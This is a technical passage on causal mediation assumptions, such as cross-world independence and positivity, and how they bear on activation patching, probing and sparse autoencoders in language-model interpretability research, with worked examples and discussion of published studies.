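A researcher can measure a head's indirect effect by running the model again, but a medical researcher has to estimate the same quantity from people who each received only one treatment. That estimate is right only if certain variables are independent of one another. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) sets out the usual conditions. In the table, A is the treatment a person actually received, C is everything the researchers measured and adjusted for, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

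| No confounding of | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | Doctors give the drug to people with a family history of strokes |
| Treatment and mediator | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | Doctors give the drug to people with high blood pressure |
| Mediator and outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and C | Salt raises blood pressure and also causes strokes in other ways |
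| Mediator and outcome across treatments | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), given C | The knee surgery example below |

Randomising the drug guarantees the first two conditions. It doesn't guarantee the others, because blood pressure itself isn't randomised. Fu and colleagues combine the last two conditions into one and call it untestable even when the treatment is random, as it was for their mice. If researchers could also randomise the mediator, that would guarantee the third condition. But *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that no physical experiment can ensure the fourth, which statisticians call cross-world independence.

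### Cross-world independence

The mediation formula needs the fourth condition because the nested outcome combines two treatments. We can write its average as:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] × P(M(a′) = m)

The first factor is the average outcome with the drug and a pressure of m, among people whose pressure would be m without the drug. We can't tell who these people are in the group that takes the drug. If cross-world independence holds, they respond like everyone else, so we can replace this factor with the plain average of Y(a, m), which we can estimate under the other conditions.

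Andrews and Didelez describe a hypothetical case where only the fourth condition fails. Knee replacement improves quality of life, partly by letting people walk faster. Suppose a gene damages the knee, which slows walking, and also causes bad scars after surgery. Replacing the knee removes the gene's effect on walking. Suppose also that half of the patients carry the gene, and that half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers walk at a normal speed after surgery.

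| | Carriers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed without surgery | slow | normal |
| Quality of life after surgery, if slow | 50 | 50 |
| Quality of life after surgery, if normal | 50 | 70 |

If all patients had surgery but kept the walking speeds they would have had without it, carriers would score 50 and the others 70, for an average of 60. The mediation formula instead gives 55, because slow walkers average 50 after surgery, normal walkers average 60, and half of all patients would walk normally without surgery.

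The gene isn't an ordinary confounder, because after surgery it affects quality of life but not walking speed, and without surgery it affects quality of life only through walking speed. If two unrelated genes, each carried by half of the patients, caused the slow walking and the scars instead, every trial that randomises surgery, walking speed or both would give the same results, but the correct answer would be 55. To tell the two cases apart without knowing about the genes, we would have to observe each patient under both treatments, with no lasting effect from the first.

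Andrews and Didelez calculated the error for 327,680 combinations of plausible effect sizes. When the outcome was binary (good or poor quality of life), the error in the direct effect was at most 0.04 on the probability scale. An error of that size can still be large compared with the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without assuming cross-world independence, the same data were compatible with any direct effect from −0.424 to 0.566.

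We don't need the fourth condition if the treatment and the mediator do not interact, because each person's direct effect is then the same whatever value the mediator takes. We can also avoid it by splitting the treatment into separable parts, but this does not remove ordinary confounding. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) shows that when the mediator has unmeasured confounders, the data place the same bounds on separable effects as on natural effects.

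### Why patching does not need these conditions

A researcher who patches a network runs it on both inputs in every pair, so nothing can influence which sentences receive the treatment. Replacing a head's output also cuts that output off from its usual causes. She can also run the trial that Andrews and Didelez regard as nearly impossible with people.

The conditions may still fail in a network. In the 1,000 pairs of sentences about Mary and John, a sentence's template probably influences both a head's output in the corrupted run and the clean run's sensitivity to that head. If so, cross-world independence is false across the pairs. But patching computes Y(a, M(a′)) for each pair and then averages, which is like knowing how fast each knee patient would have walked without surgery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the mediation effect is identifiable because the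 model and the intervention are both fully specified.

The same reasoning applies to treatment-induced confounders, variables that the treatment changes and that affect both the mediator and the outcome. In medicine, researchers generally can't use the mediation formula when these confounders are present, even if they have measured them, because the confounders usually violate cross-world independence.

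In a transformer, earlier components are treatment-induced confounders for later ones. For example, the induction head L5H5 affects the name mover L9H9 and also affects the answer through other name movers. L5H5 is therefore a recanting witness, but patching can use both of its values, one on each path.

The confounder changes what the score means, because L9H9's indirect effect includes any effect of L5H5 that passes through L9H9. A researcher who wants to know what L9H9 would contribute if L5H5 did not change needs path patching instead.

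### Prompts that differ in more than one way

Patching measures the effect of replacing one whole input with another, but researchers usually care about one particular difference between the inputs. Confounding can return if the inputs also differ in other ways, because the researcher's choice of inputs is a common cause of the intended difference and the accidental ones.

The usual corrupted sentence for the indirect object task has this problem, because it removes the repetition but also leaves out the names Mary and John. Part of L9H9's high denoising score comes from leaving out those names. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to" would remove the repetition and keep both names, although it adds a third.

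Even simple prompts can differ in several ways. *PatchLens* (2026) patches between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and calls the prompts minally different, but the two landmarks differ in city, country, age and type of structure. If a patched activation changes the answer from Rome to Paris, we don't know which of these properties it encodes.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looks for heads that represent relations such as "opposite of". The clean prompt lists "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small" and asks for the opposite of "Clean". The corrupted prompt changes the first two pairs to "House → Cold" and "Eagle → Small". This breaks the relation, but it also replaces adjectives with nouns, so a head that only detects whether both words are adjectives could get a high score. Swapping the answers instead, to give "Hot → Small" and "Big → Cold", would break the relation while keeping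 the same words.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use sentiment and topic to illustrate the general problem. If every positive text in a dataset is about one topic and every negative text is about another, no analysis of that dataset can separate sentiment from topic. The remedy is to write all four combinations, such as praise and criticism of both films and restaurants, and change one feature at a time. This works only for differences that the researcher has thought of.

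### Effects inferred from recorded activations

Confounding also returns when researchers record activations without changing them. In the invented network from earlier, E = x, L = x × E and the logit difference is x + E + 2L. On the clean input, x, E and L are all 1 and the logit difference is 4, while on the corrupted input all four values are 0. If we fit a line to these two records, the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of L, but patching L changes it by only 2. The other 2 comes from x and E, which are confounders. We can't use the records to adjust for them, because x, E and L equal one another on each input.

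A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues consider a probe that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The activations it uses may cause the refusal, but an earlier layer could equally well have caused both the activations and the refusal.

The input can be the common cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the activations of the language model BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the probes on the random copies. The words of a review determine both its sentiment and the activations, so even an untrained network's activations carry some information about sentiment.

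In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the MLPs responsible for toxic language and tried to correct for one confounder, the topic of the conversation. They were concerned that some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language, so an MLP that merely responds to politics could appear responsible for it.

They used two models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, to complete prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers grouped the prompts into three topics by clustering their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning. Toxicity ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% across the topics for Bloomz, and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

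They then estimated each MLP's indirect effect from its recorded activations, with and without weights that removed the correlation between topic and prompt. With the weights, the effect was spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. They concluded that toxicity is less localised than it appears, but they showed only a flatter curve and gave no effect sizes.

Fotouhi and colleagues present their method as a correction to activation patching, but they did not patch anything. Both their method and their uncorrected baseline were weighted analyses of recorded activations. A topic can influence a model only through the words of the prompt, so it can't confound a comparison between two fixed prompts, although the prompts may differ in topic as well as in the intended way. Topic matters in their analysis because they reduced each prompt and each activation to 25 numbers, which may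 not capture the topic fully. They planned to test the result by masking the MLPs they had identified and checking whether toxicity fell, but no later work seems to have done this.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder's features as mediators, part of the input's effect can pass through the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and the autoencoder's approximation of it. Suppose the logit difference is f + e, where f is the strength of a feature and e is the contribution of the error. On the clean input f is 2 and e is 1, and on the corrupted input both are 0. The total effect is 3, of which 2 passes through the feature and 1 through the error.

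Researchers might replace the activation with its reconstruction in every run, which removes the error. The total effect then falls to 2, and the feature appears to account for all of it. If they keep the error, they must either patch it along with the features or leave it at its clean value, in which case its effect counts as part of the direct effect.

Researchers can calculate the error exactly by subtraction and patch it like any other mediator, so it is not an unmeasured variable. But nobody knows what it represents. It can also affect the features of later layers, which makes it a treatment-induced confounder for them. If researchers regress the output on recorded feature strengths and leave out the error, it becomes an ordinary omitted variable and can bias every estimate.

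### Sampled text

So far we have discussed only logits, which the input determines completely. But many outcomes, such as whether a response is toxic, depend on text that the model samples at random. To compare two runs on such an outcome, we have to decide whether they share the same random draws.

One way to sample a token is the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and chooses the token with the largest sum. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities, and it lets us save and reuse the random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.4, and the program chooses A. If an intervention then raises A's probability to 0.7, the program will choose A again with the same random numbers. With new ones, it would choose B 30%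 of the time, although the intervention made B less likely.

Separate draws can even make an indirect effect appear where there is none. Suppose a model starts its answer with "yes" or "no" at random, each with probability 1/2 on both inputs. A later activation records which word it chose, and the outcome is 1 if the activation matches the word and 0 otherwise. Changing the input does not affect the activation, so its indirect effect should be zero, and with shared draws it is. With separate draws, the activation from the corrupted run fails to match the clean run's word half the time, so the indirect effect appears to be 0.5.

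This violates cross-world independence because the same draw influences both the activation in one run and the outcome in the other. Averaging over more samples doesn't help.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that the counterfactual also depends on the sampling method. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and an intervention makes A impossible, which raises B and C to 50% each. If a Gumbel-max program chose B before the intervention, it will choose B again. Another program draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A below 0.2, B from 0.2 to 0.6, and C above 0.6. After the intervention, B covers 0 to 0.5 and C covers the rest, so a draw of 0.55 gives B before the intervention and C after it. The two programs have the same probabilities in both conditions, so we can't tell from the probabilities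 alone which counterfactual is right.

Researchers who generate the text themselves know which program they used and can save its random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to produce altered versions of student writing. For existing text, Ravfogel and colleagues assume it was generated with the Gumbel-max method and draw random numbers that could have produced it.

They used this to look for side effects of editing a model. In one test, they changed GPT2-XL's stored location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then regenerated continuations of 500 unrelated Wikipedia sentences with the same random numbers. The edited model's text typically differed from the original by 10% to 15% in edit distance. The differences accumulate because each changed token alters the input for all later ones.

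Another option is to feed both runs the same fixed continuation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) does this with six tokens. Fixing the continuation removes the randomness, but it also blocks any effect that passes through the tokens the model would otherwise generate.

### Should papers state their assumptions?

Researchers disagree about how much patching can establish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to make "definitive causal claims". Lin and Liu argue that a measured change in output does not by itself show which mechanism produced it. They want each paper to follow the practice of econometrics by saying in its abstract whether its claim is causal and how the evidence supports it, then listing its assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining what would change if they were false.

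None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. In eight, the researchers relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as a circuit's faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

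A second audit adds little to the first. Its two coders found no such section in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. A component's indirect effect requires none of these. If noising L9H9 causes another head to compensate, the score of 0.294 correctly includes that compensation. A paper reporting this score needs to state only the two input sentences, the direction of patching, the component and the output measure.

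The assumptions matter when a researcher goes on to claim that a set of heads is the mechanism for a task. Even then, Lin and Liu are unfair to say that Wang and colleagues never considered parallel pathways, because Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers and found the backup heads. For sparse autoencoders, Lin and Liu's list includes the assumption that the features capture everything causally relevant, which fails whenever the reconstruction error affects the output.

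Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Seven language models repeated the classification and agreed only moderately, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers. The method also treats hedged claims as if they were unhedged. Joshi and colleagues therefore present the result as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, and say it should not be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

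The most common mismatch between claim and evidence was a patching result described in words that imply a unique or complete mechanism. Joshi and colleagues treat patching as evidence about average effects, and place claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt at a higher level that needs more support. This distinction hardly matters for logits, because the patched run is what would have happened on that prompt, but it is harder to establish that a mechanism is unique.

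Further experiments can sometimes distinguish between circuits that pass the same test. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B both copy the input and feed an OR gate. If we test a circuit by switching off everything outside it, A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the model's output, so we can't tell which circuit is the right description. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output turns on, which rules out the circuit with only B. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the pair. This was easy because we knew in advance which two components to test.

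## The positivity assumption

Positivity is the assumption that the analysis only needs cases that occur on their own. Setting component A to 1 while the input is 0 puts a network into a state it never reaches on its own. An experimenter can still observe the result, but a medical researcher usually can't because no patient is in the corresponding state.

Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, set out one condition for the treatment and one for the mediator. Treatment positivity requires that every kind of person in the study could receive either treatment. If C is everything the researchers adjusted for, this means:

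P(A = a | C = c) > 0 and P(A = a′ | C = c) > 0, for every c that occurs

Mediator positivity depends on which effect we want. For the outcome Y(a, M(a′)), every mediator value that occurs under the baseline must also occur under the treatment, among people of the same kind:

P(M = m | a, c) > 0 whenever P(M = m | a′, c) > 0

The mediation formula requires this because it multiplies E(Y | a, m) by P(m | a′). If a mediator value never occurs on the drug, the average E(Y | a, m) is missing for that value, but this doesn't matter if the value never occurs without the drug either, because the average then has a weight of zero.

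The condition can hold for Y(a′, M(a)) but fail for Y(a, M(a′)). Suppose that among people under 40, everyone who takes the drug has normal pressure, while half of those who don't take it have high pressure. To calculate Y(a, M(a′)), we need the stroke risk of people under 40 who take the drug and have high pressure, but there are no such people. To calculate Y(a′, M(a)), we need the risk of those who don't take the drug and have normal pressure, which we can estimate from the other half of the untreated group. We can therefore estimate the pure indirect and total direct effects, but not the total indirect and pure direct effects.

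Chatton and colleagues simulated a violation of this kind. Their estimate of Y(a, M(a′)) was 3.1% too low with 1,000 people and still 3.1% too low with 10,000. The estimate of Y(a′, M(a)) was only about 1% too low, probably because the violation made their model of the mediator fit badly.

A positivity violation is structural if the combination can't occur, or due to chance if the combination is possible but missing from the sample. No statistical method can fix a structural violation, so researchers have to change the question or the population. If the violation is due to chance, they can use a model to extrapolate from similar people. They can tell which kind they have only from knowledge of the subject.

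Chatton and colleagues looked for violations of positivity in data on 6,224 university students, of whom 1,175 had been exposed to violence in childhood. The outcome was violence towards a dating partner, and the mediator was religious involvement. They used decision trees to find subgroups in which some level of involvement was missing. One such subgroup was the 25 exposed students whose fathers had very little education and whose family income was not especially low. All 25 had some religious involvement, whereas 20% of comparable unexposed students had none.

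They found several such gaps for Y(a, M(a′)) and none for Y(a′, M(a)), so they chose the decomposition that uses the latter. The pure indirect effect was an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.03), which suggests that religious involvement mediates little or none of the effect. They present the analysis as a demonstration because post-traumatic stress is probably a treatment-induced confounder.

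### One pair of inputs

In activation patching, treatment positivity holds automatically because the researcher runs the network on both inputs. Mediator positivity almost never holds for a single pair of inputs. The network is deterministic, so on the clean input the mediator has one possible value:

P(M = m | a) = 1 if m = M(a), and 0 otherwise

Noising imposes M(a′) on the clean run, where that value has probability zero if the mediator differs between the two inputs. Denoising imposes M(a) on the corrupted run, where it has probability zero for the same reason. So positivity holds only if M(a) = M(a′), in which case both indirect effects are zero. The assumption therefore fails whenever patching a pair of inputs gives a nonzero indirect effect.

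Conditioning on a network's whole input rules out unmeasured confounding, but it also violates positivity, because the input fixes the mediator's value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a milder form of this tension in medical and social research. Adjusting for more variables makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the treatment more predictable, so fewer comparable people receive the alternative.

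We can calculate the effect despite the violation, because a network's equations assign an output to every value of m. The noising score of 0.294 for the name mover L9H9 is still the exact effect of that replacement.

We lose the guarantee that the score describes something the network does when it processes text. Training adjusted the weights to produce good predictions in the states that real text creates. The weights also produce an output in every other state, but training did not make that output useful or consistent with the rest of the model's behaviour. A patched run can therefore show behaviour that never occurs when the network processes real text.

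### Overlap across many prompts

A weaker condition is that the imposed activation could occur in some clean sentence, not necessarily this one. Even then, we have to ask whether similar activations occur rather than require an exact match, because a model accepts a finite number of prompts and so can reach only a finite number of points in a continuous space of activations.

We should also compare the sum of the patched head's new output and the bypass with the residual streams that real sentences produce. Looking at the head alone isn't enough. Its new output is always ordinary in one sense, because the model produced it on the other input, but its combination with the bypass may be new.

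For example, denoising L9H9 adds a copy of "Mary" to the stream of a prompt about Anna, Peter and Susan. The head copies names from the text, so testing more prompts with those three names is unlikely to produce a similar state. This resembles a structural violation of positivity. In other cases, the researcher may have tried too few prompts and can generate more.

Similar states become harder to find as the number of dimensions grows. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, prove a version of this for treatment positivity. They assume strict overlap, which means that everyone's probability of treatment, given their covariates, lies between η and 1 − η. This limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the groups are equally large and have p independent covariates with a variance of 1, the average difference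 between their means is at most:

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η = 0.1, the limit is 2.67 standard deviations for one covariate, 0.33 for 64 and 0.10 for 768, the dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The theorem is stated for covariates, but its proof only compares two distributions, so it also applies to a mediator's activations on clean and corrupted prompts if we require strict overlap in both directions.

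The limit tightens because small differences accumulate across dimensions. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations follow normal distributions whose means differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every dimension. The best possible classifier can then identify which kind of prompt produced an activation with 54% accuracy from one dimension and 99.7% accuracy from 768 independent dimensions.

D'Amour and colleagues show that under strict overlap no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η, so an accuracy of 99.7% implies an η of at most 0.003. Discarding the cases without overlap would not help much, because keeping only activations with at least a 10% chance of coming from each kind of prompt would leave at most 3% of them. A probe that distinguishes clean from corrupted activations almost perfectly is usually considered a success, but here it shows that overlap is poor.

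The limit is much looser if the dimensions are strongly correlated, so that most of the variance lies in a few directions. Overlap also persists if the two groups differ only through a low-dimensional summary that itself overlaps. The amount of overlap therefore depends on how many separate directions carry information about the change of input, and can't be determined from the number of entries in the activation vector alone.

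### How patching leaves the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc to show how ordinary values can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. If we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 from the centre. This is the worst case, but if we choose both points at random from the disc, about 9% of the combined points still land outside it.

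Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions, only a box whose sides are parallel to the axes contains every possible result of patching coordinates between its points. In such a box, the range of each coordinate is the same whatever the values of the others. Patching between points in a square turned by 45 degrees can produce points outside it, because its sides are no longer parallel to the axes.

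The same reasoning applies to attention heads if we treat each head's whole output as one coordinate. Patching single heads would be safe if every output of one head could occur together with every output of the others. Two heads that detect the same repeated name don't meet this condition, because noising one leaves a repetition signal in only the other. Patching a whole layer avoids the problem, but can't divide the effect among the heads.

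Moving along a straight line can also leave the natural range if that range is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering a model's activations in a straight line with steering them along the curve on which the natural activations lie. Steering in a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

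Grant and colleagues checked whether three common methods leave the natural range in practice:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Boundless distributed alignment search learns new axes for the activation space and patches along some of them, so as to change one variable in a hypothesised algorithm.

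For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match the other. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. The distances for all three methods exceeded it, although Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. None of the three methods replaces a head's whole output with its output on another input, so the experiment doesn't measure how far noising L9H9 moves the stream.

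### Harmless and pernicious departures

An unnatural activation has no effect on later computation if it differs from a natural one only in directions that later weights map to zero. If W is the next weight matrix, adding any vector v in its null space (Wv = 0) leaves the result unchanged. The difference can also be harmless if later layers use only part of the information in a number. Suppose they use only its sign, and the number is usually 5 when some other feature is present. Replacing the 5 with a 1 creates an unusual combination but doesn't change the output.

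Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs or changes behaviour in situations the researcher has not tested. Their main example is a small network with three hidden units. The output is the sum of the three units, and a positive sum means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to the activations that feed the hidden units.

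| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network assign both kinds of class B input to class A. But for the first kind it works through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

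They then add a third class, C, and a number representing the context. When this number is 0.5, the patched input still goes to class A, as intended. When it is 0.9, the patched input goes to class C, although no unpatched input does so in that context. Testing only at 0.5 would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. The use of unit 3 matters if we claim that this vector shows how the network normally recognises class A, but not if we claim only that adding the vector changes the answer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

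They do offer a way to make departures smaller when a method learns which directions to patch. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the method's training. If a patch is meant to give one variable the value u and another the value w, the penalty is based on the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with those values.

In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the patches' success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, the distance along the relevant dimensions was 0.032 after learning from behaviour alone and 0.007 after learning from the penalty alone. Both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time.

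The penalty also helped when the researchers learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, those with larger departures had lower success on the new classes, and the size of the departure explained 73% of the variance in success. But the runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain some of this relationship.

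The method has no obvious use when we patch a whole head, because there is no direction to learn. It also requires a hypothesis about which variables the network represents, which we need to choose the natural activations for comparison. A smaller departure from these activations can still activate a hidden pathway.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Concern about hidden pathways goes back at least to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which argued that patching a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion". Its simplest example is a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The table shows the result of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

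| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. One patches h₃, the unit that normally carries the signal. The other patches a combination of h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂, which could affect the output but is always 0 without the patch. Patching them together lets the variation in h₁ make h₂ nonzero.

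Both patched states are unnatural, since h₁ and h₃ are equal on every real input. The patch on h₃ is further from the natural activations (2.83 compared with 2.45), so distance alone would lead us to trust the wrong patch.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They swapped the order of the names in the first clause and searched for a direction that carries information about this order. They searched separately in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference changed sign.

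| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminates most of its effect. For the direction in the stream, removing the part that lies in dimensions the name mover heads' queries ignore makes little difference. The MLP also still has an effective direction after its weights are replaced with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the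 direction represents something the MLP learned.

The same mechanism may explain why the best places to edit a fact are not always where causal analysis locates it. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that, when patched, make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They showed that patching such a direction is approximately equivalent to a common method of editing a layer's weights. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

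Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good explanation may include such directions. To show this, they apply Makelov and colleagues' null-space test to h₃ in the copying network. Patching only the part of h₃ that the output weights use changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful fails the test.

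This calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing the null-space part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output becomes 5 and h₃ passes the test, although they state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The suspicious direction also fails without rescaling and passes with it. Their broader point still holds, because the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

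They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also reflect an unimportant change. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a fall of this size matters for a single component, because a few such components together would reverse the answer. The original logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is not trivial.

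The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce the second answer, and that a proper test would use facts other than those it was learned from.

The 46.7% correctly measures the effect of changing one direction in the MLP and leaving the others alone, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. Patching the whole MLP has almost no effect and slightly favours the right name, so changing the input normally has little influence on the answer through this MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead, and checking by other means what any direction does.

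### When an unnatural state is useful

Sometimes a researcher wants to study the unnatural state itself. If she plans to disable a head or add a steering vector, she needs to know what the model will do afterwards. She can learn this directly by measuring the effect under that intervention, whether or not any text could produce the same activations.

We also need unnatural states to test components individually when they always change together in natural ones, as A and B do in the OR gate from the previous section. Grant and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a researcher may deliberately change directions in a supposed null space to check that the network ignores them.

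The natural range also depends on the prompts that define it. An activation that never occurs in sentences about Mary and John may be common in computer code. A pathway that is dormant on one task may therefore be part of the model's normal behaviour on another, and intervening can be a quick way to find it. But this doesn't show that the model uses the pathway on the original task.

### Measuring the departure

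A researcher can start by recording activations on many natural prompts and measuring how far the patched activations lie from them. She also needs to know how far natural activations lie from one another, since even an ordinary activation may have no close neighbour in a space of 768 dimensions. For a patched head, the best place to measure is usually the residual stream after the head, because the head's own output came from a real prompt and may look normal even if its combination with the rest of the stream does not.

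*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a check of this kind on Gemma 3. After steering, patching or noising, the cosine similarity between the new activation and the original was above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. Between natural activations, the middle 90% of cosine similarities ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The paper concludes that the interventions stayed within the natural range.

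The lengths support this, but a cosine of 0.992 would be consistent with the first figure but still fall outside the natural range. Cosines so close to 1 also suggest that all the activations have a large part in common, which can hide differences in the rest. Subtracting the average activation first would make the comparison more sensitive.

Another measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger if it lies in a direction where natural activations vary little. If μ is the average natural activation and Σ the covariance matrix, the distance of an activation x is:

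D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels a flagged departure pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of changing the whole input, and harmless otherwise.

Both thresholds are doubtful. The average of D² over natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so with 768 dimensions a typical natural activation has a distance of about 28. If the library applies the formula as stated, it will flag nearly every activation. The second threshold is also mistaken, because it calls a departure pernicious when the patch has a large effect, and a patch on an important component should have a large effect. A better first threshold would be based on natural activations that were not used to calculate μ and Σ, and it would be better to look for evidence of an unusual pathway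 before calling a departure pernicious.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest checking overlap differently, by training a classifier to distinguish patched states from natural ones. If the classifier succeeds nearly every time, the overlap is poor. If it fails, the overlap may be good, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

None of these measures distinguishes a harmless departure from a pernicious one. To do this, Grant and colleagues propose finding the natural activations closest to the patched one and isolating the part of the patched activation that those neighbours can't account for. They add this part to other natural activations and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, they classify the departure as harmless, though it may still matter in a context they did not try. They also suggest checking whether the patch activates any units that natural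 inputs leave inactive, which would have exposed unit 3 in their example.

To test such checks, researchers need cases where they know the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates them by adding pathways to a pretrained model. These pathways have no effect on the test prompts unless an intervention activates them, so the model's normal computation stays the same. Researchers can then score a detector by whether it identifies the interventions that worked through an added pathway.

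## Interventional effects as a substitute for natural effects

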